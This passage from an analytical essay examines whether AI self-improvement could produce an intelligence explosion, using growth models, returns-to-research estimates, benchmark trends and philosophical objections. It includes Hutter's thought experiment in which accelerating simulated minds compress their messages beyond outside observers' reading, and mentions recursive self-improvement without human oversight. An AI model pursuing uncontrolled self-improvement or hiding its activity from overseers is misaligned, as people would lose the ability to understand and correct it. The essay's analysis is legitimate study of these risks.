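To solve the equation, collect the terms in *I* on one side, integrate, and let *I* be 1 at the start. If *p* is 1, the solution is *I* = *e*^(*kt*), which is ordinary exponential growth. For any other *p* it is

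*I*^(1 − *p*) = 1 + (1 − *p*)*kt*

If *k* is 0.1 per year, the formula becomes *I* = (1 + 0.05*t*)² for *p* = 0.5 and *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) for *p* = 2.

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

After a year the three cases are almost the same. After nine years the third is much larger than the others, and in year 10 it has no value, which is what finite-time blow-up means. Dividing the equation by *I* gives the percentage growth rate, *kI*^(*p* − 1), which explains the difference. With *p* = 1 the rate stays at 10 percent a year forever. With *p* = 2 it rises in proportion to *I*, so a machine at level 10 improves at a rate of 100 percent a year. With *p* = 0.5 it falls, reaching 5 percent by the time *I* is 4.

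Any *p* above 1 makes the level infinite after 1/((*p* − 1)*k*) years, which is year 20 for *p* = 1.5 and year 100 for *p* = 1.1. The line between infinite and exponential growth is mathematically sharp but may matter little in practice, because after ten years exponents of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 give levels of 2.6, 2.7 and 2.9.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies the equation to AI. In the simplest version, human engineers improve machines at the pace of Moore's law, doubling their performance every 18 months. If the machines start a hundred times below human level, they catch up in about ten years. They then take over the engineering, *p* jumps from 1 to 2, and the blow-up comes a little over two years later. This result depends almost entirely on the jump in *p*, which assumes that an engineer twice as intelligent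 doubles the percentage growth rate, a strong form of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Kendiukhov does not expect anything to become infinite and treats the blow-up date as a sign that one regime of growth must give way to another.

Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In a case Kendiukhov considers, the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is finite on every date. With *k* at 0.1 and a starting level of 2.7, it reaches 15 after ten years, about 1,600 after twenty and more than 500 million after thirty. It would hardly matter to people living through this that growth never became infinite. An intelligence explosion therefore requires much less than infinite growth, and most of the conventional picture survives Felten's refutation of infinite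 growth in his first post.

### What the start of a curve reveals

Real growth processes run into limits, and the usual way to model one is a logistic curve. It multiplies exponential growth by a factor that shrinks as the quantity nears a ceiling:

*dI/dt* = *kI*(1 − *I*/100)

With the same *k* and starting value, and a ceiling of 100, the solution is *I* = 100/(1 + 99*e*^(−0.1*t*)). In year 10 it is 2.67 and the exponential is 2.72, a difference too small to detect with a measurement error of 2 percent. By year 46 the logistic curve has reached 50 and begun to slow down, while the exponential has reached 99 and is still accelerating. If the ceiling were 1,000 instead of 100, the year 10 figure would be 2.71, so ten years of data would barely help anyone tell whether there was a ceiling, let alone how high it was.

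World population is the standard warning against extrapolating growth trends. *Against the singularity hypothesis* recounts how, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026 if it kept to its hyperbolic trend. Growth had been speeding up and continued to do so for some years, but then it slowed. By 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

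Fitting a hyperbola, the curve with *p* = 2, to data about AI is also less informative than it may seem. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, does this for five measures, including scores on a knowledge test, the price of running models and the time between major releases. Over a few years, a hyperbola that blows up in the distant future is nearly a straight line, which fits noisy data fairly well. For four of the five measures, the fit therefore kept improving as the blow-up date moved later, so these measures provide no evidence of a blow-up. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" abilities curved towards a definite date, in 2034. The post concludes that human excitement is accelerating towards infinity. After a reader found that three of the test scores were wrong, the author corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond,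 because the scores did not affect it.

Kendiukhov points out that we cannot tell from the present growth rate how growth will depend on intelligence later, because every candidate equation can match that rate with a suitable value of *k*. To find out, we would have to see how the growth rate changes as the machines improve or, failing that, have an argument about how research works.

### Felten's logarithm

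In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten offers such an argument. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, yet the skill of chess programs rose along a nearly straight line. He measures skill in Elo points, on a scale where a player 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, then multiplying a machine's intelligence by ten adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. The speed of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

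*dI/dt* = *k* log *I*

Over long periods *T*, the solution grows roughly as *T* log *T*. Going from 1,000 units of time to 2,000 multiplies that by 2.2, where a straight line would multiply it by 2. Felten calls this "barely more than linear", and there is no explosion in it. (Kendiukhov's logarithmic case is explosive by comparison because there the logarithm governs the percentage growth rate. In Felten's it governs the absolute speed.)

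Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds it very plausible because of his training in complexity theory, which studies how much more one can achieve with more computation. The chess evidence is weaker than the graph suggests, because Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means odds of 16 to 9, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The progress of chess programs is therefore linear when plotted in Elo and exponential when plotted in odds, and chess offers no reason to think that skill at designing AI behaves like Elo. A better chess program also doesn't speed up the development of the next one, so the chess data contain no feedback loop.

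Felten's first post also makes a weaker claim, that practically nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent, and that almost every measure of human output had sped up in the same way over the long run. He did not think growth rates could rise forever, but he asked whether they could reach 10 or 100 percent a year before technology ran out, since most people would call that a singularity. Christiano is right about the history, though his population example also shows such acceleration coming to an end.

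### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants more than Felten does. He allows that general intelligence is a meaningful notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that their intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. To show how much some authors assume, he cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He argues that a claim like that starts out improbable, so it needs a great deal of evidence rather than a few suggestive considerations.

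That seems fair, but how improbable the claim is to begin with depends on what one compares it to. It looks absurd beside the growth of companies or crop yields, but less so beside Christiano's history of the human economy. The specific claim also matters, since Bostrom's figures need far more support than Chalmers's "within decades".

Two of Thorstad's other reasons concern obstacles to acceleration. The first, which Yudkowsky's fast thinkers also ran into, is that if a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the whole goes at most ten times faster. The second is physical, since chips take factories, minerals and electricity, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. These obstacles show that acceleration must end, but not that it must end early. A tenfold speed-up, which Thorstad's arithmetic permits, would fit thirty years of progress into three.

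Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown far more slowly than the fastest-growing quantities. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects few readers to believe. In Go, protein folding and weather prediction, as in chess, exponential increases in computing power went with linear gains in performance. Some of these measures have the same problem as Elo, and the difficulty of measuring intelligence weakens the arguments on both sides. Thorstad can reasonably ask those who predict exponential growth in intelligence for a measure that shows it.

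Thorstad's strongest reason is that good ideas become harder to find, which is also the idea behind Chollet's pool of discoveries. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because spending on the research rose enormously. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the problems would be just as hard for machines.

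But the example can support the opposite conclusion. If productivity fell eighteenfold and progress stayed steady, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. The number of transistors doubled more than twenty times in the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings of output. If the output had been researchers, research effort would have grown by itself, faster than research got harder.

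### Returns to research

Whether that could happen with AI depends on a quantity called the returns to research, *r*: the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. (The semiconductor figures imply an *r* of about 5 for transistors, if cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort did. Nothing guarantees a similar value for software.)

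*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in two parts. AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The growth exponent follows from *r* in a few lines. Write *S* for software efficiency and *E* for all the research effort so far. By the definition of *r*, and in suitable units,

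*S* = *E*^*r*

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates in proportion to *S*:

*dE/dt* = *cS*

where *c* is a constant. Differentiating the first equation and putting in the second gives

*dS/dt* = *rE*^(*r* − 1) × *cS*

Since *E* = *S*^(1/*r*), the term *E*^(*r* − 1) equals *S*^(1 − 1/*r*), and so

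*dS/dt* = *rcS*^(2 − 1/*r*)

This is the growth equation again, with *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. The percentage growth rate rises only if *p* is above 1, which requires *r* to be above 1.

| Returns to research, *r* | Growth exponent, *p* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 times as long |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times |
| 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.79 times |
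| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 times |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.57 times |

When *r* = 2, progress accelerates despite diminishing returns. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 1.41, so it takes 1.41 times as much work as the last one. But there are now twice as many researchers, so they finish in 0.71 of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take less than two and a half years more, unless something outside the equation intervenes. When *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows down but never stops.

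No finite *r* gives a *p* of 2. That would require each unit of research to raise efficiency by the same percentage, however much research came before, which would mean that ideas never get harder to find. Kendiukhov's simple model therefore assumes away the problem Thorstad raises. But acceleration requires only a *p* above 1, and Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth include falling research productivity.

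The condition that *r* exceed 1 also rests on favourable assumptions. Twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done, because some duplicate others' work or wait for the same machines. If doubling the workforce raises useful effort only by a factor of 1.41, then by the same derivation *r* must exceed 2. This problem is serious when the number of chips is fixed, because the AI systems doing the research need chips for their experiments as well as to run. The value of *r* may also change, and it would have to fall as software neared the best that the hardware allows.

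Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, examined the software case in a March 2025 report, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* Any estimate of *r* from that time has to rely on data from years when people did the research. Computing power was also growing in those years, so some of the gains attributed to research may be due to bigger experiments. A useful estimate must also be fairly precise, because an *r* of 0.8 and an *r* of 1.2 look much alike in noisy data but lead to opposite outcomes. At best, such estimates indicate whether a loop would accelerate if somebody closed it. They can't show that a loop has closed, or even that progress has sped up.

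More recent evidence does include research by AI, but a single jump in the pace of progress could have either of two causes. Better tools or a new training method can raise *k* once, after which growth continues at a higher but steady rate. In a closed loop with *r* above 1, the growth rate keeps rising because the machines keep improving.

### TasteVal: how well AI chooses experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI systems can choose good experiments, a skill that AI researchers call taste. They wrote eight open-ended problems of the kind that AI developers work on. The model under test proposes an experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and must finish within 120 hours. For comparison, they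 recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half as much computing as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's o1, an older model, had a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts would have needed 7 percent of its computing to match its final score.

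The trend in the multipliers has attracted more attention than their size. From 2023 to December 2025, the best multipliers doubled about every 14 months. Since then they have doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than the figure for any one model, because the wide error bars come mostly from differences between the eight problems, which affect all the models alike.

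But the acceleration appears on only one of their two measures. When they compared the quality of the final solutions, regardless of the computing used, they found no break in the trend, and performance kept doubling every 14.6 months. This is probably because progress on a problem flattens out as work on it continues. Where the curve is nearly flat, the expert would have needed much more computing to get a slightly better result, so a modest gain in quality counts as a large gain in efficiency. Both measures are legitimate. The saving in computing is real for a laboratory short of chips, but solution quality is the better measure of whether ideas are improving faster.

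Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 solutions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a part, or contained a part that was new to the literature. None belonged in the last class, and a search of some 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found no new parts either. The experts' solutions also contained none. Of these, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent changed a part. The models therefore did no worse than the experts in this respect, but a test in which nobody invents anything can't show whether AI can supply the new ideas that continued growth may need. The experts were better at ruling out chance, which matters a good deal in research. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

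People chose the problems, supplied the data and wrote the scoring rules. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. No model's discoveries were used to build its successor, so *TasteVal* shows a speed-up in one part of AI research but not a closed loop. Jaffe and Sherburn add that if models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at running experiments, forecasts based on their trend will overestimate the pace of progress.

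### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*TasteVal* measures research ability on small problems. A record that OpenAI published in November 2026 comes closer to measuring the output of research, which is better models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should share a measure of how well their models predict text, as a basis for common safety standards. The figures are also useful for studying the Singularity because they go back to 2022 on a single scale.

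In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each piece that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

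OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after the change than in the three years before it. The usual scaling laws relate loss to computing power, data and model size by a power law, under which each further tenfold increase in computing power produces a smaller drop. A steady expansion should therefore have led to a gradual slowdown rather than an acceleration.

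The break itself may not be real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which can alter the score. The post nonetheless concludes that the acceleration is probably real. The measure also leaves out later stages of training, through which OpenAI's models improved a great deal between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The same post points out that these two models, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

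So the stretch before 2026 was slow only in pretraining, which suggests an explanation that involves no feedback from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research all at once and used the computing power it had been unable to use before. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had similarly described one model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim to know this is right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

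This is a good hypothesis, and it predicts that loss will fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone, whereas loss should fall faster still if AI researchers were driving the change and their work compounds. Nine months of data are too few to tell. The same applies to other recent breaks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started by a pseudonymous author in 2024, splits one of Epoch's indices by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then kept to a steady rate, as one would expect if both had adopted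 the same training method at different times. Coding agents could hardly have caused the 2024 break, because they were not yet good enough. In the growth equation, the two accelerations look like two increases in *k*.

A loss figure does not show who did the research behind it. AI was certainly helping by 2026, but that summer people at the leading companies were still choosing the research goals and checking the results. OpenAI's record shows a speed-up in pretraining at one company, the cause of which is still in dispute, but it does not show a closed loop. The heads of research at OpenAI and Anthropic treat the loop as something still to come. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI may help to bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities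 for pacing the frontier*, and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

### Reed's objection: better at what?

If the loop does close and *r* is well above 1, the ability to do AI research will grow explosively. A superintelligence must also be good at nearly everything else, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this broader ability would not quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

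Tom Reed observes that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Programming is an unusually easy case because the internet is full of programs, which are examples of the work itself. For most other work, people have left descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Training a model on those is like training a chess program on commentary without the games. Automated researchers might find ways to learn from far less data, but Reed argues that this would not help with the many tasks for which no relevant data exist.

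The researchers might instead simulate the tasks. But then they would need to know whether success in the simulation means success in the world, and Reed doubts that they could find out without leaving the data centre. Even in programming, passing a test does not guarantee success in practice. METR's *Notes* report a study from March 2026 in which AI agents wrote changes to real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Where success depends on what customers or voters want, Reed thinks that information does not exist until somebody offers them something and they respond. A closed system would then get better scores on its own tests and only seem to approach superintelligence.

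People cope with unfamiliar situations by learning as they go, and an AI that learned quickly enough would need little practice beforehand. Reed considers this objection but replies that researchers could not develop such a learning method without a variety of real problems to test it on. This is the least convincing step in the argument. Researchers would need some variety, but perhaps not problems from the whole economy. People become good at learning during a childhood that includes very little of their later work, and mathematics, science and programming already provide many kinds of problems whose answers a machine can check. Reed acknowledges that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

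The argument is much stronger about speed than about the outcome. A system cannot learn from drug trials and elections in a week, because it must wait for their results. But the companies that might automate their research also sell their models to many customers, so their systems would not have to improve in isolation. Reed accepts this and expects superintelligence to come through deployment, one field after another, in a world that will almost certainly look nothing like the present one within fifty years.

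## Is intelligence a quantity that can grow exponentially?

Reed asks what self-improving machines would become better at. The conventional picture is also arguably ill-defined about how much better they would become. The growth equation treats intelligence as a number, *I*. Anyone who predicts that *I* will double every few months should be able to say what a machine has twice as much of when *I* rises from 1 to 2.

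### The scale problem

Suppose the best machine's score on some test doubles every year. Replacing each score with its logarithm, or with 1 minus its reciprocal, would not change the ranking of the machines.

| Year | Score *S* | log₂ *S* | 1 − 1/*S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.94 |

The same machines can improve exponentially on one scale, steadily on another and ever more slowly on a third. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves the ranking, so if a test is good only for ranking, the shape of the curve depends on which scale we choose. The growth exponent *p* then means very little. If *dI/dt* = *kI* and *J* is the natural logarithm of *I*, then *dJ/dt* = *k*, and the exponent has dropped from 1 to 0. Changing the scale can even remove a finite-time blow-up. The curve *I*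 = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*) has no finite value in year 10, but 1 − 1/*I* equals 0.1*t*, a straight line that reaches 1 in that year.

Calling growth exponential requires an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Saying that something has doubled also requires a true zero, which the Kelvin scale has. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has either kind of scale for the general ability of AI systems, although there are several for related quantities.

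### IQ, benchmark indexes and task length

IQ is not such a scale, because it ranks a person within a population. Test designers fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 115 puts someone ahead of about 84 percent of people, and 130 ahead of about 98 percent. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the designers define it that way. If everyone became cleverer together, the average would still be 100 once the designers had recalculated it. Chiang's person with an IQ of 300 would be roughly one in 10^40, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Chiang could make the same point by describing someone far cleverer than anyone alive, but a forecast that a machine's IQ will double can't be restated without the number.

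The Epoch Capabilities Index is the nearest thing to IQ for machines. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, devised the method, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *α* = 1, a model that scores 88 percent lies two units above the benchmark and one that scores 27 percent lies one unit below it, so they are three units apart. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores.

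These intervals come from the assumed curve, and another curve could fit the scores about as well. The scale's zero and unit are conventions. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* reports progress of about 0.6 units a year among leading models, on a scale where GPT-5 originally scored 2.7. Epoch has since changed the scale, and GPT-5 now scores 150. A percentage growth rate in these scores would depend on which scale was used.

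Lewis concedes that the choice of curve matters little to the broad picture and worries more about the benchmarks. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and those released from 2024 onwards separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which the new models of 2024 were especially good. Part of the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024 could therefore come from the tests. The method can separate this effect from faster progress in the models only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape.

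METR's time horizon looks more promising because it is measured in minutes and has a true zero. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has grown exponentially. But it rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in computing.

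Lewis suggests that the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty for that person. A child who hasn't memorised the multiplication tables needs a little longer than an adult to work out 7 × 8, while an adult without training might need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics solves in an hour. If Lewis is right, steady progress in difficulty would appear as exponential growth when measured in minutes. Epoch's analysts take the logarithm of the horizon to get a roughly straight line. The length of the tasks has grown exponentially, which matters to anyone who pays for work by the hour, but this doesn't show whether intelligence has grown exponentially.

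### A measure with a ceiling

One definition does give every possible agent a number. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ in which an agent could act and receive rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more: one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. (The lengths depend on the programming language, which leaves some arbitrariness in the weights.)

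The weights add up to at most 1, and no reward exceeds 1, so Υ can't exceed 1 either. Hutter (2012) concludes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that intelligence on this scale has an upper bound. The agent that reaches it, called AIXI, would need infinite computing power, so real machines can only approach the bound. Unending exponential growth is therefore impossible on this scale. A machine that started at 0.1 and improved by 10 percent a year would reach 1 in a little over 24 years and could not improve further on this scale.

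The bound rules out what Hutter calls an "intelligence singularity", meaning infinite intelligence in a finite time, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. Whether there is room for an explosion depends on how high humans score. A human score of 0.001 would leave room for almost ten doublings, and a score of 0.5 for only one. Nobody can calculate Υ for a person or for any interesting machine. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum, since nothing suggests that evolution stopped at the best possible mind, but he says he cannot rule it out.

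Whether intelligence appears to explode can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a world that consists only of chess, where perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*, so it improves steadily until it is perfect. If *I* is the program's intelligence on this scale, then measuring it by 1/(1 − *I*) instead gives 10 at *I* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and the score becomes infinite as *I* reaches 1. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a gain of 0.001 is small wherever it occurs. But he allows that among nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide who gets everything, as split seconds do in a race. Someone who cares about who wins would then have reason to prefer the second scale.

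### Who would see an explosion?

Hutter also asks who would notice an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") living in a simulated world while ordinary people ("outsiders") watch from the real one. The computers running the simulation keep getting faster.

If the extra speed goes equally to the insiders and to everything around them, the insiders notice no change, because when their thoughts take half the time, so do the events around them. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down, and the people in it would seem ever slower but no less intelligent. If the speed-up follows a hyperbola, an endless future for the insiders fits into a finite stretch of our time.

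The outsiders see the opposite. At first they can record what happens and study it in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later their recording equipment fails to keep up. The insiders also have good reason to compress their messages, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. In the end the outsiders can measure only crude physical properties, such as the heat the computers give off. What they see also depends on whether the insiders make a fixed amount of matter compute faster or turn more and more matter into computers, in which case the outsiders may have to flee.

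The owners could instead use the extra computing power to run more insiders. No individual would then become faster or cleverer, though the society might. The owners could also speed up the insiders' minds but not their surroundings. Each insider would then have more time to think about each observation and would make better decisions, up to the point where more thought about the same facts stops helping. Hutter thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. That conclusion is too hasty, because the returns to research may exceed 1.

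Hutter concludes that an explosion might go unobserved, and asks whether it would then have happened at all. His experiment establishes that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion, but both insiders and outsiders could test for gains in intelligence. The insiders could keep a copy of an early mind, run it at their current speed and give it the same problems as its descendants. If the descendants solve problems that the copy never solves, however long it works, they have gained something besides speed. The outsiders could ask for results that are hard to find and easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Both tests can show that the descendants are more intelligent, but not by how much.

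### Szabo's three charges

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist best known for the idea of smart contracts, accepted that computers help improve computers and that this might speed up economic growth. But on his blog he called the Singularity incoherent and compared it to a religious belief.

Szabo calls the conventional picture incoherent for a physical reason. Computation needs matter, and nobody can collect matter from further away than light could have travelled. The volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, and the relative growth rate of *t*³ is 3/*t*, which falls towards zero. This argument correctly rules out exponential growth that lasts forever, but it doesn't expose a contradiction in Good or Chalmers, who need the growth to last only until machines are far more intelligent than we are. Szabo allows that growth can be faster than exponential for a time. Whether that time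 is long enough is a question of fact, so the conventional picture may be false, but it is coherent.

Szabo's argument about prediction is stronger. If a singularity is a point past which we cannot predict, he argues, then the stock market is a continuous singularity, and so is much of the weather. One can reply that we know a good deal about next year's stock market, including that there will be shares, that most prices will move by less than half, and that companies will publish accounts. People who speak of a prediction horizon mean that we would not even know what kinds of things to expect. Szabo answers that unforeseen changes of this kind have happened before. Hardly anyone in the 1440s could have pictured a society in which most people read, and hardly anyone in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. Unpredictability alone therefore does not distinguish the event Good described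 from earlier changes, though it is only one of the three meanings of "singularity" that Bostrom separated.

Szabo also objects that the idea of general intelligence ignores specialisation. Economies grow rich by dividing labour, and machines have taken over mental work one operation at a time, beginning with arithmetic, which people once counted as a leading sign of intelligence. Even if someone built a general intelligence, Szabo expected specialised machines to beat it in the market. His forecast was reasonable at the time, but it now looks mistaken. The leading AI companies of 2026 sell general models, and customers use the same model to write programs, translate letters and summarise contracts. Specialised programs still win at chess, but a general system can run a chess program, as a person can use a calculator. For Szabo's argument to hold, specialised machines would also have to be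 better at deciding when to use which specialist, and that takes fairly general ability.

### Kelly's ladder and Benzon's mission to Mars

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *WIRED*, denies that intelligence is a single quantity by which minds can be ranked. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody can, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that AI will produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind instead of one superior kind.

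The phrase "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence is not a single quantity. Suppose intelligence has a hundred separate dimensions. If one mind is better than another on some and worse on others, neither is simply more intelligent. But a machine that is better than every person on all hundred is smarter than humans on any reasonable way of weighing them. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine this way, as one that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, so his definition doesn't require a single scale.

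Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers always have to trade one quality against another. He compares this to physical strength, where machines as a class outdo us at running, lifting and cutting, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. He may be right, but this is a claim about engineering, and people can disagree with it only if "better at everything" means something.

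Test scores give some evidence of how many dimensions intelligence has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Lewis notes that the same holds for AI models across benchmarks. Each group can therefore be ranked roughly on a single scale, but the two scales don't match well, which is why a model can solve a hard equation and fail at something a child finds easy. Lewis adds that human abilities would look just as uneven to a bat, since we see very well but have very poor biosonar. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by a team that tests models for many abilities separately, argues that it is inconsistent to say models have only one to three underlying abilities while also calling their abilities jagged. This slightly overstates the conflict, since a common factor can explain much of the variation and still leave large gaps, but the argument is a good reason to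 distrust any single score.

Kelly adds that he looked for evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially and found that only the inputs were. When he asked Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil answered that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential progress in these adds levels "linearly". Kelly reads this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But if there is no metric for intelligence, as Kelly argues, nobody can say whether machines are getting twice as smart every three years. Kurzweil's levels don't settle the question either, because his answer doesn't show that each level adds the same amount of intelligence.

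Benzon (2017), in *Redefining the Coming Singularity*, compares building a superintelligence with sending people to Mars. Engineers could plan the trip because people had already flown to the Moon, unmanned craft had landed on Mars, and the physics was well understood. He writes that no concept of intelligence was clear enough to plan a machine around in a similar way, and that no existing machine was as close to intelligence as the Moon landing was to a Mars landing.

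Benzon was right about the concept, and nine years later he still is. But his comparison with a flight to Mars assumes that people can build only what they understand. Pachocki describes modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from the simple and rather opaque process of training a program to predict text. Developers choose the data, run the process and find out afterwards what the result can do. They can forecast the prediction error fairly well, but, as Don't Worry About the Vase reports, Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels of error. This would be a bad way to fly to Mars, but it has produced much of what Benzon considered unlikely to come from a plan. His comparison is still a strong reason to distrust detailed forecasts, but it gives much weaker support to his view that superintelligent computers won't come in the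 foreseeable future.

### The Remote Labor Index

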